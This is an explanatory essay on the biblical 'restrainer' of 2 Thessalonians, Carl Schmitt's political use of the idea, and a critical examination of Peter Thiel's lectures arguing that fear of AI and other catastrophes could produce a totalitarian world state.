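# The Katechon: Saint Paul's Restrainer, Carl Schmitt, and Peter Thiel's Argument about AI and the Antichrist

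## The restrainer in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians

The katechon, or restrainer, is an unnamed power or person in the New Testament that holds back a final lawless ruler, whom Christians came to call the Antichrist. The word now appears in arguments about AI because of the investor Peter Thiel. Since 2023, he has used it for whatever prevents fear of AI and other dangers from leading to a world state, one government with coercive power over everyone. Thiel draws on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who revived an old interpretation of the restrainer as political order.

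All of this rests on 2 Thessalonians 2:6-7, the only two verses in the Bible that mention the figure. Anthony Bartlett, a former Catholic priest who writes on biblical interpretation, compares it in *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* to the Loch Ness monster, perhaps photographed once and never seen again. So little text allows many interpretations, and Powell (1997) counts more than a dozen proposals in *The Identity of the “Restrainer” in 2 Thessalonians 2:6-7*.

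### What the passage describes

The letter addresses a young Christian congregation in Thessalonica, a port in Macedonia. Its members had heard, through a prophecy, a spoken message or a letter falsely sent in Paul's name, that the Day of the Lord had come, the day on which Christ returns to judge the world. Translators differ on whether the rumour was that the day had come or was only near. The Vatican's *New American Bible* (2002) has "at hand" in verse 2 and "already present" in the notes. If the day had already come, their alarm is easy to understand, because Paul's first letter had promised that they would rise to meet Christ in the air, and they were still in Thessalonica. Powell thinks they feared that they had lost their salvation. The first letter also warned of sudden destruction when people say "peace and safety", a phrase that Thiel takes up.

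Paul answers that the day cannot have come, because a rebellion (in Greek *apostasia*, a turning away from God) must happen first, and the man of lawlessness must appear. This man exalts himself above every god, takes his seat in the temple of God and claims to be God. Paul takes this description largely from the Book of Daniel, whose visions allude to Antiochus IV, the Greek king who tried to set up a statue of Zeus in the Jerusalem temple in the second century BC.

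The next two verses are about the restrainer. Paul writes that the Thessalonians know what is holding this man back, "that he may be revealed in his time". The "mystery of lawlessness" is already at work, but someone restrains for now, until he is out of the way. Then the lawless one appears openly, and the Lord Jesus kills him with the breath of his mouth. Paul then goes back to describe what the lawless one does before his death. With Satan's power behind him, he works false signs and wonders and deceives people who have refused the truth. God sends those people a delusion so that they believe the lie, and condemns them.

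In their 1976 handbook for Bible translators, reproduced on translation.bible, Paul Ellingworth and Eugene Nida sort the events into those already under way, those still to come before the Day of the Lord, and those of the day itself. The restrainer belongs to the first group. On the usual reading, it keeps the man of lawlessness from appearing before his time, but it does not keep the world free of evil, since lawlessness is already at work.

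Critical commentators are about evenly divided on whether Paul wrote the letter. Doubters point to differences in style and theology from 1 Thessalonians, which scholars accept as Paul's, and tend to date the second letter to around AD 80. Those who think Paul wrote it date it to 51 or 52. Foster reopened the question in 2012 in *Who Wrote 2 Thessalonians?*, when he thought the consensus that only seven of the letters attributed to Paul are authentic was crumbling. Early Christian interpreters did not doubt that Paul wrote the letter.

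### A thing in one verse and a person in the next

Both verses use a participle of the verb *katechō* with the definite article, but the gender changes from neuter in verse 6 (*to katechon*, "what restrains") to masculine in verse 7 (*ho katechōn*, "he who restrains"). The neuter suits a force, an institution or an activity and the masculine suits a person, so an interpreter can propose a pair, such as an empire and its emperor or a message and its preacher. A single referent can also explain both forms. Powell argues that Paul meant the Holy Spirit in both verses, using the neuter in verse 6 to agree with the neuter noun *pneuma* ("spirit") and the masculine in verse 7 because the Spirit is a person. The New Testament scholar Douglas Moo objects that New Testament writers use neuter forms for the Spirit only to agree with the word *pneuma* itself, which does not occur in these verses.

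Besides the problem of gender, the verb lacks the object it normally takes. Word for word, verse 6 begins "and now the restraining (thing) you know", and translators supply the "him" or "it" of English Bibles. Elsewhere in the New Testament the same verb can mean keeping hold of a message, owning property or holding someone captive. The notes in the Vatican edition record a view that the participles don't refer to restraint at all, but mean "the seizing power" and "the seizer". On this view, they refer to a spirit of false prophecy that had gripped the congregation much as the god Dionysus was supposed to grip his worshippers. Ellingworth and Nida see a difficulty in reading the power as an evil one that holds people prisoner, since it is unclear why it would have to leave if another evil power is to take its place.

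Verse 7 also lacks a main verb, and its last clause, "until he is out of the way", does not name its subject. Most readers take the subject to be the restrainer. The theologian Douglas Farrow, in *Engaging Agamben on the Time that Remains* (2022), thinks it may be the man of lawlessness. The verse would then mean that someone restrains until the man of lawlessness emerges, and Paul would never mention the restrainer's removal, although Farrow still expects the restrainer to withdraw.

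### Who or what restrains

The traditional answer is that the restrainer is Rome. Early in the third century Tertullian, a Christian writer in Roman Carthage, asked what the obstacle could be except the Roman state, whose break-up into ten kingdoms would bring in Antichrist. The passage is in his treatise on the resurrection, in the chapter headed *Other Passages Quoted from St. Paul*. The best argument for this answer, from Chrysostom's *Homily 4 on Second Thessalonians* some two centuries later, is that it explains why Paul is so obscure. If Paul had written openly that the empire would dissolve, the Romans would have destroyed him and his fellow believers as enemies of the state. Chrysostom adds that while people fear the empire, nobody will willingly exalt himself, but once it dissolves, the lawless one will exploit the anarchy and try to seize the government "both of man and of God".

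The main difficulty with identifying the restrainer as the Roman Empire is that the western empire fell in the fifth century and the eastern in 1453, and Christ did not return. Later readers passed the role to other powers; *Restrain* (Frey, 2019) mentions Charlemagne's empire, the Holy Roman Empire and the Catholic Church. These transfers preserve the reading but make it harder to test, because almost any surviving power can then be the one Paul meant. Identifying the restrainer as the emperor is also awkward because Chrysostom hears an allusion to Nero in the "mystery of lawlessness", so emperors would represent both lawlessness and the power restraining it. Nero also came to power only in 54, after the date that defenders of Paul's authorship usually give the letter.

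Augustine does not commit to an interpretation in *The City of God*, written in the early fifth century while the western empire was failing. He says that the Thessalonians knew what Paul meant, but that later readers lack their knowledge. He writes of verse 7, "I frankly confess I do not know what he means." He grants that the Roman interpretation is "not absurd", and marvels at the audacity of people who expected Nero to rise from the dead or come out of hiding as Antichrist. He also reports a reading that does not involve the empire, in which the mystery of lawlessness is the crowd of hypocrites inside the church, and "he who now holdeth" is the believer, whom Paul is urging to hold on to the faith until the hypocrites leave.

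Others identified the restrainer as the Holy Spirit. Powell, who defends a version of this view, can cite Theodore of Mopsuestia and Theodoret among the ancients. On this view, if the man of lawlessness has Satan's power, it should take God's power to restrain him. Chrysostom knew the idea but rejected it, arguing that Paul had no reason to hide the Spirit's name and that the Spirit's miraculous gifts had ceased long before, yet the lawless one had still not come. Powell replies that Paul wanted to keep the information from opponents, but he has to guess what they would have done with it, whereas the danger of predicting Rome's fall is plain. Powell must also explain how God's Spirit could be "out of the way". He proposes that the Spirit stops restraining through the church when Christ takes believers from the earth, before a final period of suffering. That will persuade readers who already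 expect such a rapture, but by Powell's own account the wording of verse 1 allows for it without proving it.

The preaching of the gospel fits the two genders, with the message in verse 6 and Paul, the missionary, in verse 7. It also gives the delay a purpose, since in Mark 13:10 the gospel must reach all nations before the end. But preaching to the nations is a condition for the end, not a force that holds a man back. And if Paul is the restrainer, his death should have brought the end. In the first letter he had counted himself among "we which are alive" when Christ returns, which suggests he did not think he had to die first. Powell avoids this problem by making the gospel the thing in verse 6 and the Spirit the person in verse 7, with the church as their instrument.

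Farrow, following the biblical scholar Colin Nicholl, argues that the restrainer is the archangel Michael. The strongest evidence is Paul's debt to Daniel, where Michael protects God's people against hostile powers (chapters 10-12). A later Jewish text also applies the word *katechōn* to him. The argument depends on Daniel 12:1, where most translations have Michael "arise" just before an unequalled time of trouble. Nicholl contends that the verb can also mean ceasing to act, and that the trouble makes better sense if the protector is standing down. An angel can obey an order to stand aside, and no event in political history refutes this reading. But in the same verse the people are promised deliverance "at that time", which suits a Michael who rises to help. An angel also doesn't explain the neuter in 2 Thessalonians 2:6. Farrow has to read that verse to mean that the Day of the Lord is delayed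 simply because the man of lawlessness must appear first.

Paul may also have been writing about a crisis that ended within his lifetime. In *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part II*, Bartlett adopts a proposal by the scholar Douglas Campbell and connects the letter with the emperor Caligula, who in AD 40 planned to put a statue of himself as Jupiter in the Jerusalem temple and sent 30,000 troops to install it. Petronius, the general in charge, seems to have delayed until the imperial guard killed Caligula in 41. The restrainer would then be Roman administration, represented by officials like Petronius. This would explain why the letter mentions the temple, why its readers already knew what the restrainer was, and why Paul never mentioned it again. But it requires dating the letter about ten years earlier than usual, and Paul says that Christ will kill the lawless one, whereas Caligula's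 own guard killed him. Bartlett accepts that Paul expected the end and that his thinking moved on when it did not come.

Each of these identifications has a serious difficulty. Rome best explains Paul's caution, and Michael best fits Paul's use of Daniel, but Augustine's admission that he did not know what Paul meant is still a reasonable response to the evidence.

### The Antichrist and Armageddon

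The word "Antichrist" comes from the letters of John, not from this passage. 1 John 2:18 mentions one Antichrist still to come and "many antichrists" already present, who had left the Christian community. Early interpreters identified the coming Antichrist with Paul's "man of lawlessness". Tertullian, quoting 2 Thessalonians, explains the "man of sin" (a variant of the same phrase) as Antichrist, and Augustine says nobody can doubt that Paul means Antichrist.

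The word "Armageddon" comes from Revelation 16:16, where it names the place where demonic spirits gather the kings of the world for battle. People later used the name for the battle itself. Paul describes no such battle; in his letter, Christ appears and defeats the man of lawlessness with his breath. Paul also doesn't give the man of lawlessness a world government. In Revelation 13, the beast has authority over every people and nation, and Christian tradition merged the two figures. The restrainer is separate from all of these. It opposes the lawless one but does not defeat him, and Christ comes to do so only after the restrainer has gone.

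### The price of delay

On the usual reading, the man of lawlessness appears only after the restrainer has gone, and Christ returns only after the man has appeared, so the restrainer also delays Christ's return. Frey calls the figure Janus-faced because it holds back both the outbreak of evil and evil's final defeat. She concludes that if worldly government has this function, it is unclear whether one should hasten its end or work to preserve it.

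Tertullian expresses both a wish to delay the end and a wish to hasten it. In *The Apology*, he tells the Roman authorities that Christians pray for the emperors because only the empire's survival holds off the dreadful end of all things, and that in asking for delay they are "lending our aid to Rome's duration". In *On Prayer*, written for fellow Christians, he wonders how anyone who says "thy kingdom come" can ask for the age to go on longer, and wants the kingdom to come "with all speed". The difference in audience may explain some of this, but a believer could sincerely hold both wishes, dreading what the lawless one will do while longing for what follows him.

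Mark 13:10 gives a reason to welcome more time, if people have yet to hear the gospel. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben takes nearly the opposite view. In Farrow's account, Agamben counts every established authority as the restrainer and thinks it hides the freedom from law that Christ has already brought, so Christians have no reason to protect it. Paul does not decide between these views. He writes that the lawless one will appear "in his time", which suggests that God has fixed the timetable. In verse 15 he asks the Thessalonians to stand firm and keep to what he taught them, but he never asks them to support or oppose the restrainer.

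## Carl Schmitt's restrainer: political order that delays the end

Carl Schmitt (1888-1985), a German jurist from a poor Catholic family, sided with the restrainer, which Paul never asked the Thessalonians to do. He became known for his studies of emergency power under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, and joined the Nazi party the year Hitler destroyed the republic.

Political theology is the study or use of religious concepts to explain or justify political authority, and modern discussions of it usually start from Schmitt's book *Political Theology* (1922). He argued there that the main concepts of modern state theory are theological concepts in secular form. For example, he compared a ruler's suspension of the law in an emergency to a miracle, which suspends the laws of nature. When he later took up the restrainer, he went beyond analogy and asked which real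 powers had filled the role of this biblical figure. In a 1974 letter he called this the key question of his political theology, yet he published little on it. *The Concept of Katechon in the Thought of Carl Schmitt* (Uchaev, 2023) counts ten texts that mention the restrainer, some only in passing.

### An empire that expected to end

Schmitt defines the restrainer most fully in *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), a history of international law. ("Nomos" is Greek for law, and Schmitt uses it for the division of land on which a legal order rests.) He writes that in the Christian Middle Ages "empire" meant a power within history that held back the Antichrist and delayed the end of the age (quoted in Prozorov, *The Katechon in the Age of Biopolitical Nihilism*, 2012). According to Schmitt, the empire was always understood to be temporary, and it lasted only as long as the idea of the restrainer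 was alive. His definition applies the Roman reading of Paul to the German kings who wore the imperial crown.

The definition describes what medieval people believed about their empire. Schmitt was less cautious in his post-war notebooks, published after his death as *Glossarium*. He wrote there that every great medieval emperor believed himself to be the restrainer, "and so indeed he was".

Belief in a restrainer mattered to Schmitt because it solved a problem that had puzzled him for years. If Christ may return at any moment, there seems to be little point in governing, building or planning. The belief makes such work worthwhile because political order can delay the end, though not prevent it. *From the Commissary Dictator to the Katechon* (Collison, 2021) quotes a 1928 diary entry in which Schmitt imagines a crowd waiting for a miraculous king. When the king doesn't come, the more efficient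 people put up huts, organise food and turn the crowd into a workforce, although officially everyone is still waiting. "How strange", Schmitt adds. In *The Nomos of the Earth* he calls the problem "eschatological paralysis" and says that belief in a restrainer provides "the only bridge" from it to a great historical power like the medieval empire.

The word "only" is too strong, because the theologian Oscar Cullmann had already proposed another solution in a 1936 essay, which Collison thinks Schmitt probably read. For Cullmann, the task during the delay is to preach the gospel, which doesn't require an empire.

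The imperial crown gave the emperor who acted as restrainer "concrete tasks and missions", such as leading a crusade, and he was supposed to lay it down when he had finished. It did not make him a king over other kings. He was also not a sovereign in Schmitt's sense, which is whoever decides on the exception, that is, when an emergency justifies suspending the law. The office decayed when royal dynasties began to treat the crown as their own property towards the end of the thirteenth century. When rulers disregard the restrainer, Schmitt calls the result "Caesarism", a form of power he considers typically non-Christian.

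Collison compares this emperor with the commissary dictator of Schmitt's early work, who is modeled on the Roman dictator. The Roman republic appointed a dictator for a particular task and a limited time, to protect the existing constitution. A sovereign dictator sets up a new one. The emperor and the commissary dictator each have a definite task, a limited term and a public office, and neither is sovereign. Collison admits that the link is somewhat speculative, since Schmitt never made it. Uchaev objects that a commissary dictator answers to a higher authority on earth, whereas the emperor's commission came from outside worldly politics. That may overstate the difference, because in Schmitt's account the pope assigned the emperor his missions. Uchaev also notes, more convincingly, that Schmitt's restrainer not only preserves an order but also renews it, as Charlemagne did.

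### The candidates

Schmitt first used the idea in print in April 1942, in an article for *Das Reich*, a Nazi propaganda weekly. The title means "Accelerator against its will". Such an accelerator tries to hold a development back but speeds it up instead, and Schmitt gave this role to the United States. Timothy Howles, in Genealogies of Modernity's *Holding Open the Present*, thinks the article makes the German imperial project the restrainer. But the examples Uchaev finds in it are an Austrian emperor and a Polish marshal. The table lists the main candidates from this article and later texts, mostly from Uchaev's references.

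| Candidate | Where Schmitt names it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The medieval Christian empire, including Otto the Great and Frederick Barbarossa | *The Nomos of the Earth*; "The Unity of the World" (1951) | Held back the Antichrist and the end of the age |
| Byzantium | *Land and Sea* (1942) | Protected Italy against Islam |
| Emperor Franz Joseph | *Das Reich* article (1942) | Restrainer for Austria-Hungary |
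| Józef Piłsudski | *Das Reich* article (1942) | Restrainer for Poland |
| Tomáš Masaryk, first president of Czechoslovakia | *Glossarium* | Restrainer for Europe and western liberal democracy |
| Britain | *The Nomos of the Earth* | Restrainer for parts of the Mediterranean and the route to India |
| The Jesuits; the Catholic Church | *Glossarium* | Possible candidates only |
| The philosopher Hegel | *Glossarium*, a verse of 1953 | "The last Katechon" |

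Collison, drawing on earlier surveys, adds the emperor Rudolf II and the United States, though the title of the 1942 article makes the United States a doubtful entry.

Most of these powers preserved a particular state or region, which is much less than delaying the end of the world. Uchaev therefore takes them as analogies, in which Franz Joseph was to Austria-Hungary what the restrainer is to the world. Masaryk's case supports this reading, because Schmitt opposed liberal democracy all his life and is unlikely to have credited its defender with holding back the Antichrist. Schmitt also warned in 1950 against using the concept as a general label for conservative or reactionary tendencies. That leaves the medieval empire as the only candidate he named with confidence, and he was thinking mainly of the dynasties that ruled until 1125, before Barbarossa.

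Schmitt also rejected some candidates for the restrainer, including Winston Churchill, the French wartime premier Georges Clemenceau and the American diplomat John Foster Dulles. Churchill and Clemenceau had both led countries at war with Germany, so national resentment could explain their exclusion just as well as any theoretical reason.

### The fear of a united world

When Schmitt wrote about his own century, he said less about the Antichrist and more about technology. In 1951 he gave a lecture at several Spanish universities, which the University of Murcia printed as *La unidad del mundo* ("The Unity of the World"). In it he warned against a single organisation of human power that would plan, direct and dominate the whole earth. He did not object to world trade or the postal union. He argued that unity is not good in itself, since Satan's kingdom is also a unity and the confusion of Babel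 may be better than Babel's unity.

He thought technology was pushing the world towards this unity, because it produces ever larger organisations and makes the planet smaller. The American statesman Henry Stimson had said in 1941 that the earth was no bigger than the United States had been in 1861, and too small for two opposed systems. If so, the winner of the Cold War would rule the whole world. It did not matter much to Schmitt which side won, because Lenin had wanted one electrified earth and the western masses also believed that technical progress would bring paradise, although technology had made people more powerful without making them better.

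History could then end in two ways. The first is that society comes to run entirely by technical rules. Schmitt thought of history as a series of events that happen once and never recur, so such a society would no longer have a history. The second is that humanity commits suicide, which Schmitt argues it has the means to do once technology has joined all people into something like a single person.

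The lecture ends with an alternative that scholars have often missed because the German version of January 1952 lacks the section on the restrainer. In the Spanish text, Schmitt says that only Christian views of history, including belief in the restrainer, make possible "la recta concepción de la unidad del mundo", the right conception of the unity of the world. Uchaev concludes that Schmitt allowed for a "true" universalism alongside the false one of technology and economics. The medieval empire and the Jesuits, after all, had universal ambitions. This is hard to reconcile with *The Concept of the Political*, where Schmitt defines politics by the distinction between friend and enemy and concludes that a world state embracing all humanity cannot exist. Uchaev acknowledges this tension and suggests that it may be why Schmitt dropped the section from the German version.

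The Spanish text shows that Schmitt did not oppose every kind of world unity, but he says very little in it about the right kind. He brings in the restrainer near the end, apologises for doing so, and offers it only as an illustration. Earlier in the lecture, he describes the European international law of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as a unity of the world that rested on a balance among several powers. The right unity could therefore be a common law among independent powers, without a world state.

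### How would anyone recognise the restrainer?

Schmitt was sure that there had always been a restrainer. In December 1947 he wrote in his notebook that one must be able to name it for every epoch of the last 1,948 years: "The place was never unoccupied, otherwise we would no longer exist." He reasoned that the world would have ended without a restrainer, and since it has not ended, there must have been one. The argument is valid, but its first premise rests on faith, and it does not identify the restrainer. Any power that existed at the time can take credit for the world's survival, and nobody can disprove the claim while the world goes on.

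Schmitt expected people to agree on the names once the concept was clear, but he never made it clear enough. *Carl Schmitt frente al espejo del katechon* (2025) notes that he did not settle whether the restrainer is spiritual or political, or even whether it is a person. By 1953 he was calling Hegel, who died in 1831, the last restrainer, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the place was never empty. To resolve this, Uchaev suggests that the world could survive for a while without a restrainer because destructive processes take time. That is reasonable, but it gives up Schmitt's 1947 argument, because our survival would no longer show that there is a restrainer.

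Schmitt comes closer to a test in a note from June 1948, where he writes that the restrainer is recognisable because it does not aspire to a centralised unity of the world but lays down the imperial crown. He adds that even anarchic chaos is better than "nihilistic centralization". Giving up power when the task is done does set a ruler apart, but people have to decide whether to support him long before they can see whether he will do so. In September 1949 Schmitt also identified the restrainer with hunger, need and powerlessness, and with those who do not rule, which would exclude nearly everyone in the table.

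In TORCH's *The Apocalypse According to Carl Schmitt*, the historian of ideas Hjalmar Falk argues that Schmitt sided with Hitler in 1933 because he was obsessed with catastrophe and believed in order as a principle. If that is right, Schmitt looked for a power to hold back chaos and chose one that started a world war and murdered millions. Hitler plainly fails Schmitt's 1948 test, but Schmitt wrote that test down three years after Hitler's death.

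How far the idea of the restrainer guided Schmitt in 1933 is uncertain. He later dated his interest in it to 1932, but he did not use it in print until 1942, when he used it in a Nazi weekly. Church Life Journal's *Can Schmitt's Political Theology Be Redeemed* mentions a suspicion that he exaggerated his Christian commitments after the war to cover for his collaboration. His notebooks don't suggest much remorse. In an April 1949 entry, which Villacañas Berlanga uses as the epigraph to *Schmitt*, he says he would rather have Hitler's enmity than the friendship of the returning emigrants and humanitarians.

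### Objections and a defence

Jacob Taubes, a philosopher of religion who corresponded with Schmitt, thought Schmitt wanted only for the state to survive and chaos not to rise to the top, "No matter what the price". On this view, the restrainer is whatever keeps chaos down. Calvin Dieter Ullrich reports in *Carl Schmitt* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2018) that Schmitt apparently welcomed this interpretation. Ullrich also cites Steven Ostovich's objection that Schmitt attacked his fellow jurists for treating law as a mere instrument, then reduced politics to doing whatever maintains order.

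Uchaev replies that not every state can be Schmitt's restrainer, since Schmitt excluded Caesarism and preferred chaos to some kinds of order. The texts support this reading, but they date from after the Second World War, and Taubes's description fits Schmitt in 1933 better.

The best defence of Schmitt is that he wanted to contain apocalyptic politics. Falk (2022), in *The modern Epimetheus*, distinguishes people who think a final struggle will bring a perfect age from people who only want to put off a catastrophe, and places Schmitt in the second group. Rulers who always expect their empire to end cannot promise a thousand-year kingdom, and a politics of delay leaves salvation to God. This explains why Schmitt disliked Marxist revolution, and it is a good reason to distrust any leader who offers redemption, including the Nazis, who promised a new age of their own. Falk calls it a paradox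 that Schmitt supported Hitler on the basis of a view of history wholly opposed to that of fascism.

Agamben's objection is more fundamental, because he denies that power restrains lawlessness at all. He starts from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who justified the state as protection from a war of all against all. Agamben argues that a sovereign who can suspend the law keeps that lawless condition inside the state. On his reading, the restrainer and the lawless one are the same power before and after it is unmasked, and Paul wants the restrainer out of the way so that redemption can begin. Prozorov adds that Paul could not have meant a Christian empire, since none existed when he wrote.

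That counts against Schmitt, but Agamben's reading is also hard to reconcile with the text, where the lawless one arrives with Satan's power only after the restrainer has gone. His reading also makes every government equally illegitimate, although someone living under a constitutional state in 1932 had good reason to care about the differences between governments.

Prozorov argues that protection turns into the violence it was meant to stop. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Roberto Esposito, in which a state uses some force to protect its people from force, much as a vaccine uses some of a disease to protect against it. If the state sees danger everywhere, it will use force everywhere. The Nazis set out to protect the biological health of the German people, saw degeneracy throughout the population, and killed on that basis. In 1945 Hitler's demolition order exposed the Germans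 themselves to death. Prozorov concludes that the genocide was an exercise of restraint rather than a failure of it.

This is a serious objection to the view that fear of chaos makes a government safe, but it does not show that all restraint ends this way. By Prozorov's own account, Nazism differed from more moderate restrainers in defining the danger biologically, and that difference explains much of the result. An emperor who has a definite task and then gives back his crown has fewer opportunities to find enemies everywhere.

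The Innsbruck theologian Wolfgang Palaver reads Schmitt's restrainer through René Girard, who held that communities stop fighting among themselves by uniting against a scapegoat and treating the resulting peace as sacred. According to Experimental Theology's *The Antichrist and the Katechon* (2025), Palaver's 1995 article *Hobbes and the Katéchon* brought the restrainer to the attention of Girard's followers. *The Friend and the Enemy* (2025) summarises a later version of this reading, in which Schmitt's restrainer turns conflict inside a state into war between states, and so protects people from their own violence by giving them an enemy. Palaver considers this restraint pagan because it uses violence to prevent worse violence and holds back Christ as well as the Antichrist.

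Lamb and Primera (2019), in *Sovereignty between the Katechon and the Eschaton*, reject the idea that Hobbes's state is a secular restrainer. Schmitt's definition of politics as friend against enemy, however, supports Palaver's criticism of him. *The Friend and the Enemy* grants that Schmitt may have cared more about self-protection than redemption, and replies that people still need protection until the end comes. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about delaying Christ's return, but it does not answer Palaver's main charge that this kind of peace needs someone to fight.

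## Thiel's argument that fear of catastrophe leads to a world state

Schmitt thought technology was pushing the world towards a single organisation of power. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks fear of technology could have the same effect. He describes the Antichrist as a ruler or system that comes to govern the whole world by promising to save people from Armageddon, his word for any catastrophe that destroys civilisation.

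Thiel mostly presents this argument to invited audiences, according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026). Journalists obtained recordings of his San Francisco lectures, and in Nashville guards confiscated notebooks, pens and make-up, according to Smiley's *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (2026). But a local newspaper had full transcripts within an hour of the first Nashville lecture, as Motycka reported in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures*. Thiel and Sam Wolfe have also published two essays in the American religious magazine First Things: *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), on the Antichrist in literature, and *The Pope and the Antichrist*, on Pope Benedict XVI.

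| Date | Occasion | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Lecture in Paris | Second-hand reports |
| October 2024 | Two-part interview for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford | Transcript |
| September-October 2025 | Four lectures in San Francisco | Leaked audio, quoted by journalists |
| November 2025 | First essay with Wolfe | Thiel's own text |
| March 2026 | Lectures in Rome | Press reports and a few remarks by Thiel |
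| July 2026 | Second essay with Wolfe | Thiel's own text |
| September-October 2026 | Four lectures in Nashville | Leaked recordings and attendees' reports |

The Hoover Institution transcript has the fullest version of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Technology can now destroy civilisation.
2. People who fear this will accept a ruler who promises safety.
3. Stopping dangerous technology everywhere takes a world government and total surveillance.
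4. Nothing outside such a state could check it.
5. The world state deserves more worry than Armageddon, because almost nobody worries about it.

### Fear as a route to power

Thiel takes the dangers of technology seriously. In the first half of the Hoover Institution interview, he follows René Girard, who read the biblical prophecies of the end as predictions of what people would do with ever more powerful weapons. Thiel says there is some truth in all the fears about nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI-guided weapons and environmental damage. He complains that the people who worry about these dangers are not apocalyptic enough, because most worry about only one.

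People who work on AI risk agree with Thiel on this, and many of them expect more from AI than he does. The effective altruism movement funds much of the work on AI risk, and *EA as Antichrist*, a post on its forum, quotes his estimate that AI is roughly as big as the internet was in the late 1990s. The estimate matters because strict controls seem excessive for a technology on the scale of the internet, but not for one that could end civilisation. Thiel doesn't say clearly which of the two he is arguing about.

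Thiel uses fear to explain why people would submit to the Antichrist, which two works of fiction leave unexplained. In Vladimir Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World*, written a few years later, a gifted and apparently benevolent man comes to rule the world. Benson's Antichrist becomes President of Europe and then of everywhere else. Thiel jokes that the Antichrist in these stories just gives hypnotic speeches of which nobody can remember a word. He thinks the atomic bomb gave people a motive to submit in 1945. A film about the bomb from the following year was called *One World or None*, and Thiel argues that the Antichrist would take power "by talking about Armageddon all the time".

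Fear helps governments gain powers. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* compares Thiel's thesis with Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan*, a history of how the American state grew through emergencies. A world state is much harder to create, because frightened nations also fear each other. The atomic bomb is the best test so far of whether fear can produce one. In their 2025 First Things essay, Thiel and Wolfe recall that a book calling for world government became a bestseller in 1943, that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer thought permanent peace required one, and that President Kennedy revived the idea in 1963. No world state followed, and they themselves say that the Cold War interrupted the project.

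They also discuss the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion to frighten the Americans and Soviets into forming a world government. The trick works because the supposed enemy comes from another planet. But companies in particular countries build AI, so those countries' rivals have good reason to distrust anyone who offers to control it for everybody.

### Would stopping AI take total surveillance?

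Thiel takes the link between safety and surveillance from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can do little to stop individuals before they act, states cannot reliably solve their most serious shared problems, and people have many different motives. Bostrom concludes that a general ability to protect such a world would require far more preventive policing and global governance.

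Thiel is right that Bostrom's solution would involve a great deal of surveillance, but he leaves out Bostrom's conditions. Bostrom's paper presents a hypothesis, and the case for surveillance depends on how likely it is to be true. Bostrom says this in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of him. The commenter adds that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only if something like a biological weapon becomes so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. In his conclusion, reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he calls the reason for more surveillance and policing "pro tanto", meaning that other reasons can outweigh it. Thiel also says Bostrom's solution would force people not to hold too diverse a set of views. But Bostrom's conclusion is about a world that still contains many people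 with diverse motives, which is why he thinks it would need so much policing.

Thiel says that controlling AI would require someone to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". That would be true if anyone could build a dangerous system on a laptop. But training the most capable systems takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which are much easier to detect than keystrokes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that AI smarter than people would probably kill everyone, has proposed controls of this kind. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track chip sales, make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The proposal is alarming, but it leaves separate states in place and does not require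 anyone to watch ordinary computer users. Thiel's argument becomes stronger, however, if researchers learn to train dangerous systems with far fewer chips, because tracking chips will then no longer be enough and governments will want to monitor many more people.

### A state with nothing outside it

Thiel is most persuasive on the danger of unchecked power. His interviewer, Peter Robinson, cites the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who argues that very large governments can be good if they follow Christian ethics and leave each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel replies that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and that decisions about nuclear weapons or the climate would all go to the top, never to the city of Palo Alto. He compares a world state to East Germany with no escape, and expects high taxes because nobody could move away to avoid them.

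Courts, elections and regional governments could restrain a world state, but if they failed, dissidents would have nowhere to go and no foreign power could help them. Thiel therefore thinks a totalitarian world government would be irreversible, and he counts it as an existential risk as big as nuclear war or engineered disease. He may be too sure of this, since he also says that the world state "doesn't quite work" and could still end in Armageddon. In their 2025 essay, he and Wolfe also doubt that the World Government in the Japanese comic *One Piece* can last. But that government has already ruled for eight centuries, which is long enough to count as a catastrophe.

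This is a good reason to limit any body that regulates AI, but leaving AI unregulated would not remove the danger. A company or government with much better AI than everyone else could also gain unchecked power. One commenter on *EA as Antichrist* points to research on how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. Thiel accepts part of this. The post quotes him as saying that computers could give China "more powerful Leninist controls", and that a future in which only the next large language models mattered would be uncomfortably centralised.

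### Does neglect make a danger important?

Thiel says we should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it". His evidence is that people can talk about Armageddon without embarrassment, whereas anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds like someone from another planet. This shows only that the word is taboo, since people discuss totalitarianism and surveillance states all the time.

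Thiel's better explanation for the neglect is that people overlook the dangers of a world state because they see it as the solution to other dangers. That is plausible, since people often examine a solution less carefully than the problem it is meant to solve. But neglect does not show that a danger is large. Almost nobody worries about an attack from Mars, for example. If two dangers are equally serious and equally easy to reduce, it makes sense to work on the one that fewer people are working on. Thiel would first have to show that they are equally serious, and he admits that such probabilities are hard to estimate when we have only one world.

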